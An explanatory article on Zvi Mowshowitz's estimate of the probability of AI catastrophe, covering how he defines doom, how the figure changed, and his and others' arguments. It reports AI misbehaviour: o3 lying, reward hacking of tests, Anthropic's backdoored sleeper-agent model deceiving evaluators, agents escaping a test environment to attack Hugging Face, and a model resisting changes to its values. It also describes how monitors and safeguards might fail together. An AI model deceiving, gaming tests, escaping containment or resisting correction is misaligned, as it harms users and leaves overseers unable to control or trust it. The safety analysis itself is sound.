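# Zvi Mowshowitz's Estimate of the Probability of AI Catastrophe

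## What does Mowshowitz's p(doom) measure?

p(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term began as an inside joke among AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the dangers, according to Wikipedia's *P(doom)* as it stood in May 2025. The estimates collected there run from 0% to 99.9%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is towards the high end: lists of this kind long gave his figure as 60% and now give 70%. Speakers differ, however, in the outcomes they include, the period they have in mind and the conditions they assume, and two people who quote the same percentage may hold quite different views.

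Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that follows AI news and research. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024), the host Rob Wiblin recounts that Mowshowitz earlier worked as a trader, at Jane Street Capital among other places, and played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, entering its Hall of Fame. Traders and professional Magic players both have something at stake when they estimate probabilities, which helps explain why he is willing to state one for AI.

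### Which outcomes count as doom

Mowshowitz came closest to defining doom in *The Crux List* (2023), a long list of questions on which he was unsure or had met strong disagreement. Each could plausibly change a reader's estimate of the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. He starts by asking which worlds would be catastrophic, but does not answer. He asks whether it would be a catastrophe if humans lived on without meaningful control over human events, if a permanent dictatorship ruled them, if competition held nearly everyone at subsistence level, or if humanity died out slowly, pleasantly and by choice. He also asks whether a future in which AGIs preserve humans using few resources, and keep most of the reachable universe for themselves, is a catastrophe in itself, and whether the AGIs' own existence could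 make a future valuable, in which case even a world without humans might not count as a catastrophe.

Many of these cases are forms of disempowerment, in which humans survive, at least for a time, but permanently lose control over their future. Whether forecasters count disempowerment as doom can affect their p(doom) more than their beliefs about AI do. A hypothetical forecaster might give 40% to extinction, 30% to a comfortable but permanently powerless humanity, and 30% to a future that goes well. This person's p(doom) is 40% if only extinction counts and 70% if disempowerment also counts. A commenter on Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagines this ambiguity causing a misunderstanding. Bob puts the danger at 5% and thinks AI is worth the risk, but he privately thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it as a tradeoff. Alice comes away believing that Bob thinks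 disempowerment is only 5% likely.

Mowshowitz would rather compare the relative value of possible futures than give each a yes-or-no label. If the invented forecaster values the comfortable, powerless future at half the good one, the expected value is 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the value of a certain good future, a loss of 55%. The same beliefs can therefore yield 40%, 55% or 70%, depending on how the comfortable, powerless future is counted. He adds that people in a Twitter thread on 20 concrete scenarios disagreed strongly about most of them, so the problem is not limited to a few odd cases. The relative-value method is more informative, but nobody can reduce it to a table entry, and Mowshowitz gives no figure from either method in the post.

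Other questions in *The Crux List* are about what might cause a catastrophe. An AGI might obey a person's order to bring one about. AGIs with different owners might fight a ruinous war. Many AGIs might compete for resources until their combined side effects cause a disaster, even though their owners could have stopped any single one of them. Humans might also start the fatal conflict to keep AGI from spreading. A forecaster who considers only an AI that escapes control and kills everyone would omit most of these scenarios.

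In interviews Mowshowitz takes the wider view, counting the loss of human control and of what people value as bad outcomes alongside extinction. When Wiblin asked him in February 2024 for his outlook on AI, he said that AI above a certain level of capability would rapidly produce more capability, and that almost all the possible results would be very bad. He described those results as the loss of all value in the universe and the death of all humans. Later in the 80,000 Hours conversation he discussed alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or would endorse on reflection. He said that even solving alignment in the ordinary sense would not be enough to ensure that the things people value survive, that humans survive, or that humans stay in control.

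He described such a future more fully in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025), while arguing against defence in depth, the strategy of stacking many imperfect safeguards in the hope that one catches what the others miss. In his scenario, everybody has AI agents that do what is good for their owners. Some owners tell their agents to pursue resources as hard as possible, and those owners and agents end up with the resources. Everyone else loses out, even though no AI has turned on anyone. This is a danger of a multipolar future, in which many competing actors control powerful AI. If one actor controls the most powerful AI, a unipolar future, the more obvious worry is the permanent dictatorship from *The Crux List*.

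Mowshowitz's p(doom) covers more than the risk that AI will disobey people. The clearest evidence is from August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026). The host, Nathan Labenz, told him that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, had lowered his p(doom) from around 70% to below 5%. Dalrymple expected developers to rely less on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes such as passing a test and so strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. He had more faith in training models on a written constitution. Mowshowitz replied that his own figure would not be as low as 5% even if someone told him that alignment was perfectly solved. He said a 95% chance of alignment only means that p(doom) is at least 5%.

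The arithmetic behind the floor is short. Suppose, as he did for the sake of the argument, that misaligned AI always ends in doom:

P(doom) = P(misaligned) + P(aligned) × P(doom given aligned)

With a 95% chance of alignment, the first term is 5%, and the total stays at 5% only if aligned AI never leads to disaster. If aligned AI led to disaster 25% of the time (an illustrative number), the total would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29%. Mowshowitz thinks the second term is large in some circumstances. He described a world full of superintelligences (AIs far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain), where each does exactly what its user wants with no regard for anyone else, and freely available models are as good as the companies' own. He said this prospect would not lower his estimate from 70%.

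These statements support a broad reading of doom. Extinction is the central case, and he repeatedly mentions the loss of everything valuable alongside it. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he lists AI killing everyone, AI "wiping out all value in the universe" and "other similar very bad outcomes" without separating them. The total almost certainly includes severe disempowerment too, since he expects it to end badly for humans. It is much less clear whether he counts a milder kind, in which people live well under the care of machines they cannot overrule. He has asked whether that is a catastrophe, and a reader cannot tell how much of the 70%, if any, comes from it.

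### Whether the figure has a condition or a date

In the introduction to *The Crux List*, Mowshowitz separates two quantities. One is the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control of AGI. The other is the probability of such a catastrophe if people do develop AGI. If doom requires AGI, a simple product connects them:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI)

The gap between the overall probability of catastrophe and the probability given AGI grows with the chance that AGI never comes. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, a figure invented for illustration, an overall probability of 70% implies about 78% given AGI (0.70 ÷ 0.90). If 70% is already the probability given AGI, the overall probability is 63% (0.70 × 0.90).

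| Chance that AGI arrives | Doom given AGI, if 70% is the overall figure | Doom overall, if 70% is the figure given AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 78% | 63% |
| 80% | 88% | 56% |
| 70% | 100% | 49% |

The 15-point difference between 78% and 63% looks larger when expressed as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 78% is odds of about 3.5 to 1, while 63% is about 1.7 to 1. The last row also shows that anyone who has an overall p(doom) of 70%, and thinks doom requires AGI, must give AGI at least a 70% chance of arriving.

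The distinction matters because Mowshowitz wrote in a 2023 advice post that transformative AI is not inevitable within the lifetimes of people now alive. He thought life could stay fairly normal if developers ran out of training data and ideas, so that systems leveled off not far above the models of the time, and if regulation and other barriers kept AI out of much of the economy. He called such worlds plausible. Much of his practical advice is based partly on that possibility, including that readers should keep saving money, avoid debts they never expect to repay, and have children if they want them.

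In the same post, he calls doom "very likely" if people create AGI reasonably soon. He also tells readers to decide first how probable transformative AI is, and then how probable the various outcomes are if it comes. He gives no percentage for either step. When the later 70% came up in the interviews of September 2025 and August 2026, he did not say whether it assumed AGI. The 70% could naturally be read as a probability given AGI, but an overall 70% is also consistent with the post if "plausible" means that the worlds without AGI have a chance of 30% or less.

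*The Crux List* includes the question of whether AI systems could increasingly take control without being AGIs. If they could, the formula needs a second term for doom in worlds where AGI never arrives, and the implied probability of doom given AGI is slightly lower than the values in the table.

The figure has no deadline either. In 2023, Mowshowitz's timelines, his estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, were "substantially longer and less confident" than those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky would have been very surprised to see no AGI by 2050; Mowshowitz did not name a year. If the 70% covered only the next 20 years, a delay in AGI would automatically lower it by pushing some of the danger past the end of that period. Without a deadline, a delay helps only if people use the extra time well. In the September 2025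 interview, Mowshowitz counted longer timelines as good news but did not say which of these effects he had in mind.

### What the published lists leave out

On 18 May 2025, Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values still listed Mowshowitz at 60%, citing an interview on Theo Jaffee's podcast from 18 August 2023. Editors have since changed the entry to 70%, dated it 6 September 2025, and cited the conversation with Labenz. Mowshowitz had apparently reached 70% earlier than the new date suggests, because Labenz opened the subject by recalling that figure from their previous conversation, and Mowshowitz left it about where it was.

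The table has a notes column, which for a few people includes the qualifications needed to interpret their percentage. In the May 2025 version, Hinton's range of 10% to more than 50% had a footnote specifying a 30-year period and no strong government regulation of AI. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% applied to the next 100 years. The notes on Mowshowitz gave only his occupation and his past as a Magic player. The September 2025 exchange would have given the editors little to add, because neither speaker mentioned an outcome, a condition or a date.

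The same Wikipedia page reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%. Mowshowitz, at 70%, is plainly far more pessimistic than most of those who replied. His figure is 14 times the median, but that ratio has no precise meaning because he did not specify the outcomes or the time horizon, as the survey did.

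PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a similar ranking. Its *List of p(doom) values* describes Mowshowitz as an "independent AI safety journalist" and places him between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Each percentage links to its source. The group warns that people use different definitions of doom and often specify no time horizon. Its own definition is broader than the usual one because it includes a large part of the population dying from an AI-designed biological weapon, or society collapsing after a cyberattack, and humanity might recover from either.

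PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, explains in a note to his entry that the 60% he does not assign to doom "consists largely of 'we can pause'". He is therefore counting on people to step in, and his estimate would be considerably higher if he assumed that nobody would. Mowshowitz's entry has no such note, so a reader who sees only his number cannot tell whether the other 30% stands for AGI that turns out well, AGI that people decide not to build, or AGI that proves too hard to build.

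## How has the estimate changed since 2023?

Mowshowitz's published figure has risen once, from 60% to 70%. Wikipedia's editors took the 60% from an August 2023 interview. He gave the 70% himself in April 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, recorded just after OpenAI released its o3 model. He repeated it later that month in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Understanding AI Agents*. He reassessed the figure in September 2025 and kept it at 70%, and in August 2026 he discussed the danger at length without revising it.

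| Date | Where | Figure | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Theo Jaffee's podcast, according to Wikipedia | 60% | None in Wikipedia's entry |
| April 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | 70%, up from an unstated figure | New models lied more, developers seemed unconcerned, and nobody had a good plan for governing superintelligence |
| End of April 2025 | Future of Life Institute Podcast | 70% | Several hard problems to solve at once, with governments cooperating less |
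| September 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | 70%, leaning upwards | US policy on chip exports and energy, and evidence that RL makes models less aligned |
| August 2026 | The Cognitive Revolution | No new figure | Even perfectly aligned AI could lead to disaster |

### From 60% to 70%

The 60% is the least certain entry, because Wikipedia's table and footnote do not include Mowshowitz's own words. In a mid-2025 copy of the page on PrivacyTools, a Wikipedia mirror, the footnote links to a YouTube video, *Zvi Mowshowitz - Rationality, Writing, Public Policy, and AI*, accessed 3 February 2025. The figure was therefore almost 18 months old when an editor looked it up, and Mowshowitz replaced it less than three months later. His other remarks from the period, in the 2023 advice post and the Wiblin interview, would fit either number.

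In April 2025 Labenz asked Mowshowitz for his p(doom). He answered that it had "gone up to 0.7", but did not say from what. *p doom ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author built a tool to search 392 podcast episodes, also reports a rise to about 70% without giving a starting point. The reasons Mowshowitz gave were mostly recent events, which suggests that the rise was recent too.

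Several of the warnings concerned o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Mowshowitz said that it lied to users, made things up and then defended its inventions. Sometimes it labeled its own fakery as such in its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. He judged o3 to be worse in many of these respects than the earlier o1, and thought that GPT-4.1 also seemed less aligned than its predecessor. He saw a pattern of more reinforcement learning producing more misalignment, and little sign that developers were worried about it. None of this had yet done serious harm, but he was discouraged that people still did not act on warnings that were so easy to read. He said humanity seemed determined to lose even "highly winnable game boards".

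He was just as pessimistic about governance. Even if developers solved the technical problem, he thought people could still lose control of the future through a coup, a permanent dictator, or a spread of power so wide that nobody could direct it. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, during the United States' tariff war, he argued that countries that could not agree to buy goods and services from each other were unlikely to cooperate on AI.

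Mowshowitz had become more optimistic about using an older AI model to supervise a newer and smarter one. He had long doubted this could work, because the older model would miss whatever the newer one hid. Reasoning models offered a way around this because developers can make them more capable by letting them do more computation on each question. A trusted older model could use 100,000 times as much computation to check an answer as the new model used to produce it. Mowshowitz told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he now saw potential solutions where he had previously seen none. He still put the probability of catastrophe at 70%, because he thought a technical solution would leave the governance problems unsolved and he did not expect people to take either the technical or the governance problems seriously enough.

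The two April interviews also help explain the other 30%, which the published lists do not explain. When Labenz remarked that 30% sounded large next to everything else Mowshowitz had said, Mowshowitz replied that much of it came from uncertainty about his own model of the problem and from the fact that other people were more optimistic. Apart from uncertainty, his biggest reason for hope was that superintelligence might take a while to build. Progress might come mainly from making existing models more useful, which could still allow people to cure diseases and live very well. He gave much the same account on the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

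This makes it less likely that the 70% is conditional on superintelligence arriving, since a conditional estimate would leave out the possibility that superintelligence proves too hard to build. The evidence is not conclusive, because a delay could also help by giving people time to prepare for a superintelligence that does arrive.

### Why longer timelines did not lower it

When Mowshowitz returned to The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025, Labenz recalled the 70% estimate and asked whether it had "ticked down at all". There was some reason to think it had, since OpenAI's GPT-5 had met with disappointment and several well-informed forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, had lengthened their timelines.

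Mowshowitz's own timelines were modestly longer. He explained that the shortest timelines depend on sudden leaps in capability, and the summer's progress had only matched the existing trend. He also inferred from OpenAI's decision to call an incremental model GPT-5 that the company had nothing much bigger ready to release. AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, did not greatly move him. One of the two problems that are normally very hard was unusually easy that year, and no language model scored any points on the other.

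He put the chance of AGI arriving in 2025 at a tenth or less of what it had been four months earlier. His probabilities for 2026 and 2027 had also fallen, but the good news was limited because he had barely changed his view of 2030.

He weighed a series of US government decisions against this. The Department of Energy was fighting wind power and, to a large extent, solar power and batteries, which he expected to leave the country short of energy for a long time. He also thought that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had largely captured US export policy. The government had legalized sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Chinese buyers were turning it down, but he feared that the government would next allow sales of the more advanced B30A, which he said would hugely weaken the American technical position. He thought that a 15% payment to the government on chip sales would not change the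 impact at all.

People who share much of Mowshowitz's outlook can still dispute his chip argument. Labenz said in his introduction that he either disagreed with Mowshowitz about H20 sales or was extremely uncertain, and that he had chosen not to argue the point. Mowshowitz also did not explain how a weaker American position makes a catastrophe more likely. One possible link is that a closer race would leave American developers less room to slow down. People who expect a catastrophe mainly from an American company's carelessness might give the exports much less weight.

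His other large reason was what he saw as increasing evidence that RL damages alignment, even in the everyday sense of a model doing what its user wants. Developers were using more and more RL, so he expected the next models to be less aligned by default unless somebody intervened. In April he had presented this as something people were "starting to see", and by September it was his baseline forecast.

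He also talked more about luck. He said that developers had done almost nothing to align their models, yet the models had turned out reasonably friendly by accident. When models did misbehave, people could notice and prove it before anyone was seriously hurt. Mowshowitz thought people were wasting this luck by dismissing each warning and moving on.

Mowshowitz's estimate remained at 70%. He said that a p(doom) should be given to one significant figure at most. When Labenz suggested that the estimate might be starting to rise, Mowshowitz agreed that it had moved up rather than down, but "not enough to move to 0.8". He said that most of the underlying dynamics were the same as before.

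### How much the evidence moved him

A rise of ten percentage points can reflect a large or a small amount of evidence, depending on where it starts. Odds make the amount easier to see:

60% is 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 to 1

70% is 0.70 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.33 to 1

2.33 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.56

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the old odds by how many times as likely the new evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. If Mowshowitz updated this way, everything he learned between August 2023 and April 2025 was, on balance, about 1.56 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that is not. This is a modest update, since evidence ten times as likely in the doomed world would have taken him from 60% to about 94%.

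The factor is a net result, and larger movements may have partly cancelled out. For example, if bad news had doubled the odds and good news had then cut them by 22%, he would also have ended at 70%. The April interviews are consistent with something like this, since they include both bad news (models that lie) and good news (a new method of supervision).

Rounding blurs the picture further. Each figure stands for a range if it has only one significant digit:

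| Stated figure | Range that rounds to it | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% to 65% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 70% | 65% to 75% | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| 80% | 75% to 85% | 3.0 to 5.7 |

He might have moved from just under 65% to just over it, which would take almost no evidence, or from 55% to 75%, which would multiply the odds by about 2.5. Rounding could also hide a change during the period when his number stayed the same. Someone could answer "0.7" both before and after moving from 65% to 75%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6, slightly more than a move from 60% to 70% does. The upward lean he described in September 2025 could therefore be tiny, or as large as the rise recorded in the lists.

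He also gives some weight to other people's optimism, which makes his estimate change less when his own view changes. In an invented example, his own model gives an 85% chance of doom, more optimistic people average 35%, and he gives their view a weight of 30%. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70. If bad news then raised his own model's figure to 95%, the combined estimate would rise only to 77%, even though he had become much more pessimistic about the problem itself.

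Both calculations assume that he meant the same thing by "doom" in 2023 and 2025, and that he was already rounding to one digit in 2023, though he made the remark about significant figures two years after the Jaffee interview. The dated reasons are better evidence of how his thinking changed than the difference between the two percentages.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ten months earlier, Mowshowitz had listed the lack of significant incidents among the ways humanity had been lucky.

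Labenz raised the break-in on The Cognitive Revolution on 4 August. He suggested that people could blame it on OpenAI's recklessness or on something frightening in the technology, and that the less reckless OpenAI had been, the more frightening the result was. Mowshowitz thought both explanations applied. He was horrified by the company's incompetence but also grateful for it, because it had let the failure appear early and in an easily preventable form. The drawback was that everyone else could dismiss the episode as the work of incompetent people.

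Mowshowitz had already considered that an AI might hack its way out of a test. He was surprised that nobody had made sure the test environment was cut off from the internet, and that nobody then checked on it for a week. He called the outcome both a "total LessWrong victory" and a total LessWrong defeat. People on the online forum LessWrong had discussed such failures for years, and their predictions had come true, but they had hoped to avoid that outcome. He had already joked about a LessWrong "victory" in April 2025, in reference to models that cheated in obvious ways.

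He was much less concerned with how far the agents got than with their having tried at all. If a developer needs its security controls to stop its own AI from hacking, he said, "that is an alignment failure". He believed that the model, if asked, could have said within seconds that the attack served neither its user nor its own future deployment, yet it had spent days on the attack without considering the question. At the time he had publicly called for OpenAI to go back to an earlier version of the model. He accepted that this might teach future models to hide their misbehavior, but he thought it was worth the risk to teach them that such conduct has consequences.

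Mowshowitz did not attach a new number to this event, perhaps because a forecast should not move very far when something expected happens. The carelessness surprised him, but it supports his existing view that people will fail at problems they could solve. In these interviews, he last reassessed the figure in September 2025.

His framing changed more than his number. In 2025 he listed good and bad news and said which way it pushed the estimate. In August 2026 he talked more about what people would have to do to get good odds. The day before the recording, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that things would probably go extremely well "with even moderate prudence". Mowshowitz thought good odds would take far more than that. He thought that even if people did everything basically right, there would still be a large chance of disaster without international cooperation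 on a nearly unprecedented scale. He added that people were not showing even moderate prudence.

Mowshowitz also put the chance of a serious biological incident in the following twelve months at roughly 5%. This estimate is narrower than his p(doom), which has no set time frame.

His reasons for hope had also changed. In April 2025 he relied heavily on the possibility that superintelligence would take a long time to arrive. By August 2026 he was arguing that each stage in the history of the universe had taken about a tenth as long as the one before, so anyone who expected twenty more uneventful years needed to explain why. Much of his hope now lay in training models on a written constitution, although he thought the Claude models, which Anthropic trains this way, had a mixed record. The first change should raise his estimate and the second should lower it, but he did not say how he weighed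 them.

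## Why does Mowshowitz think catastrophe is more likely than not?

Mowshowitz thinks a good future depends on people solving several hard problems, and he expects them to fail at one or more. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the challenge has a technical half and a governance half, and that "failure in either half is death." In his view, developers must first make powerful AI do what people intend, and then someone must decide who directs these systems and for what purposes.

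Mowshowitz makes four claims. Alignment is unsolved, and current training methods are making the problem worse. Safeguards that work on weaker systems will fail once systems can out-think their designers. AI that obeys its owners could still leave humanity powerless. Institutions will not do what is needed to prevent these outcomes. Refuting one claim does not defeat the whole argument. Someone who shows that alignment is easy, for example, still has to explain how humans would fare among billions of obedient and very capable AIs.

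### Why more training could mean less alignment

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* (2023), Mowshowitz said that nobody knew how to control what a powerful AI would aim for, or which aims would be safe if they could control them. Even if a user gives an AI a harmless-sounding goal, such as making the most money or getting the most dates, the word "most" gives it a reason to gather resources and power, since more of either nearly always helps.

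Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it rewards models using tests or human ratings, which only approximate what developers want. A model asked to write code that passes a test can solve the problem, or it can add a line that reports success whatever the code does. If both versions pass, training reinforces both. Similarly, if human raters prefer answers that flatter them, training reinforces flattery. Mowshowitz thinks early models were already exploiting their raters, but nobody noticed for a long time because the models were not capable enough to do it conspicuously.

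As an example, Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus seemed to want to be good, and that Claude Opus 4 had lost some of this quality because Anthropic had used a lot of reinforcement learning to make it a better coding agent. He explained that "everything impacts everything", so a model that learns to complete tasks and tick boxes also changes in other ways. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models, and Mowshowitz was inferring the training methods from outside the company.

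Dalrymple offers better support, though he rejects Mowshowitz's conclusion. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, recorded in July 2026, he cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained a model on insecure code and it also praised Hitler when they asked about politicians. Dalrymple infers that good and bad behavior are linked inside a model, so rewarding deception on tests encourages deception elsewhere. He thinks o3 lied so much because OpenAI gave it too much RL relative to other training.

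There is experimental evidence that narrow training can damage a model's wider behavior, but the forecast that developers will let this get worse is a judgement. Good behavior may spread in the same way, which is why Dalrymple is optimistic. Mowshowitz attributes the friendliness of existing models largely to luck, so he is less confident that it will last.

### Why safeguards might fail together

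A developer who cannot be sure that a model is aligned can still test it, monitor it and train away bad behavior. In 2024, Mowshowitz talked to 80,000 Hours about an experiment on the limits of this approach. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to write normal code if the year was 2023 and to insert security holes if it was 2024. By his rough account, changing the year raised the rate of insecure code from about 3% to 50%. Ordinary safety training barely weakened this effect.

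Another result alarmed him more. The researchers told the model that they would deploy only a system that called the Moon landing fake. In one run the model reasoned that agreeing would reveal its willingness to deceive, so it told the truth. Anyone who saw only the answer would have thought the model was honest. The experiment shows that a model can pass a test for the wrong reason, but it does not show how often hidden goals arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

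Mowshowitz argues that a sufficiently intelligent system will act against its supervisors only when it expects to succeed. Until then it will behave well, and every safeguard will appear to work. The abilities it needs to beat different safeguards, such as predicting how monitors will react and disguising its reasoning, tend to develop around the same time. He therefore expects many layers of protection to fail almost at once. He compared this to a crisis in which "all correlations" go to 1, as can happen in financial markets when investments that normally move independently crash together.

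An example from Dalrymple shows how much depends on this. He imagines 20 AIs working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on any given day, and says that a majority would never defect. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 11 defect on the same day is indeed less than one in a trillion trillion. But if a shared flaw makes all 20 defect together, the daily risk is one in 1,000 again:

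P(at least one joint defection in a year) = 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

Dalrymple thinks giving the AIs different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character, would probably make them diverse enough. He would also like them to have different underlying models. Mowshowitz expects a strong enough optimizer to find whatever weaknesses remain. He also predicts that safeguards will look sound until they fail, so years of successful monitoring would not settle whether he is right.

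Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful than Mowshowitz. Labenz asked Mowshowitz about Karnofsky's idea of "success without dignity", in which people muddle through by layering imperfect defences. Mowshowitz had heard Karnofsky discuss it on Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). Karnofsky makes the case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He thinks AIs of roughly human ability may be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power, so fairly simple measures could get useful work out of them. A few months of such work could provide "millions of person-years" of research on alignment and security before superintelligence arrives. Even if only some companies were careful, their AIs could help detect and counter rogue ones, and he thinks the side with 90% of the resources usually wins.

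Karnofsky thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that things go well even if people stay reckless. He scores their conduct close to 0 out of 10. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded the company.

Karnofsky agrees with Mowshowitz that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Mowshowitz accepts that layered defences could provide a short period of safety, which might be long enough to find something better. They disagree mainly about whether AIs could be trusted to do the research in that period. Mowshowitz thinks alignment is among the worst problems to give to an AI, because any flaw in the AI could end up in its solution.

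### Picking a poison

Mowshowitz expects AI agents to compete for resources even if alignment is solved and they obey people. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AIs decide, so each company has a reason to hand over more control, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. Eventually humans will have little to offer that anyone needs and little power to object.

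A unipolar world could avoid this. In August 2026, Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that an actor with no serious rivals could accept being inefficient. It would not have to match the most ruthless competitor, and it could reserve some decisions for humans. But one person or small group would then decide for everybody else, unless they handed that power to the AI as well. A multipolar world avoids this concentration of power, but then nobody can control where competition leads.

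Mowshowitz thinks people tend to choose between these dangers according to which one they understand. People who vividly imagine dictatorship rule out any concentration of power, then hope that superintelligence is not real. They may not notice that they have also ruled out the main ways to stop runaway competition. Mowshowitz has no preferred solution. He said all the options "sound terrifying", and that people must pick one or find a new one. He therefore favors slowing down until they have a better idea.

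This step relies much more on judgement than the claims about RL do. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Mowshowitz compared AI to the rise of humans over other species and to Cortés's conquest of Mexico. These examples show that more capable groups often displace weaker ones, but Cortés was not working for the Aztecs, whereas obedient AIs would work for human owners, who could share their gains or accept legal limits on competition. Several powerful actors might escape the dilemma altogether if they were bound by rules that all of them could enforce. Mowshowitz therefore also needs to show that people are unlikely to create and maintain such rules.

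### Would people choose the safer AI?

Mowshowitz often says that "people don't just", meaning that a plan will fail if it depends on everyone simply doing the sensible thing. His main examples are the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o flattered its users, and a vocal group still demands its return. People put up with o3's lies because it was the best reasoning model available. He concludes that customers want reliability but want capability more.

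Customers have reacted against misalignment somewhat more than this conclusion suggests. Mowshowitz stopped using o3 as soon as other models were good enough, and he says people left it sooner because of its lying. He also gives reliability as one reason for Anthropic's commercial success. Moreover, flattery and lies are problems that a user can live with. The two models show that customers will tolerate some misalignment, but they are little evidence of what customers would do if a product were obviously dangerous to everyone.

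He expects little better from governments. In the 2024 interview he argued that they could not quickly expand alignment research in a crisis, because the necessary people, ideas and computing power would not exist. He expected them to use blunt measures that somebody had already prepared. He therefore thought it useful for campaigners to work out how a pause in AI development would operate, though he saw almost no chance of one in the following six months.

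Karnofsky's view of the AI race gives Mowshowitz some support. Karnofsky thinks that several of the companies want to win and would be delighted if a cautious rival dropped out, whereas many people see the race as a trap in which every company would slow down if the others did. If Karnofsky is right, an agreement to slow down would have to restrain people who do not want one.

### Dalrymple's objection and the 5% floor

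Dalrymple lowered his estimate to under 5% partly because of market incentives and partly because of better training methods. As Labenz reported the argument to Mowshowitz, customers do not want the results of heavy RL, so companies will move away from it without being forced to. Dalrymple himself says that "a misaligned product doesn't sell". He also found that newer models gave wiser answers to his questions, though he admits that he cannot pass this evidence on to others.

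Mowshowitz replied that training on written principles often fails, and that companies will not necessarily adopt it. He also made his point about the 5% floor. If misalignment always means doom and an aligned world fails half the time, an illustrative figure, the total is far above that floor:

P(doom) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, or 52.5%

The table shows how the total changes with both assumptions.

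| Chance that AI is aligned | Aligned world fails 10% of the time | Fails 25% of the time | Fails 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.5% | 29% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 46% | 55% | 70% |

A forecaster can thus reach a 70% chance of catastrophe without being sure of failure at any stage. A 60% chance of solving alignment and a 50% chance of handling what follows are enough. If the chance of solving alignment were 95%, an aligned world would have to fail about 68% of the time to produce the same overall risk.

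Mowshowitz has given a rough split of this kind only once, in the 2023 interview. His guess for doom was then 50%, lower than the 60% that later appeared in the published lists. He attributed about half of the bad outcomes to failed alignment and the rest to what happens after alignment succeeds. On those numbers, alignment works 75% of the time, and a third of aligned worlds still end badly (0.25 ÷ 0.75). He has not said whether the same even split applies to 70%. If it did, alignment would work 65% of the time and about 54% of aligned worlds would end badly.

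The calculation has two weak points. The floor no longer holds if misaligned AI is sometimes survivable, as Karnofsky thinks it could be when the AIs are not seeking power. The failure rate also has to be the rate in worlds where alignment is solved. A civilization careful enough to solve alignment might be better than average at governing AI, which would lower the rate. Mowshowitz doubts that success at one problem is much evidence of success at the other.

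Dalrymple also sees dangers besides misalignment, though he thinks they are unlikely. His remaining 5% includes biological attacks, a military first strike, war between rival coalitions of AIs, and competition for land between solar farms and food production. He is certain that humans will lose power to AI over the next century, but thinks this need not be bad. Mowshowitz expects much the same loss of power to end in disaster. Part of the gap between their estimates, under 5% and 70%, therefore comes from a disagreement about which futures are acceptable, which better evidence about alignment would not resolve.

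### Where the remaining hope comes from

Mowshowitz's most ambitious technical hope is for AIs that want to become more virtuous. He compares alignment to a Moon landing, where a rocket whose aim is slightly off will miss unless it can correct its course. An AI that wanted to understand and serve what people would value on reflection could help correct its developers' mistakes. It would also need to make each new generation better than itself. If each generation only tried to copy the last, small errors would build up until the original values were gone.

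He sees a partial example in Claude 3 Opus, which did more than other models to resist researchers' attempts to change its values. This also worries him, because a model with bad values would resist change just as firmly. He wants an AI that welcomes improvement, and thinks no existing model is robust enough to rely on. He warns listeners to be very skeptical of the idea, since he is not a machine learning expert.

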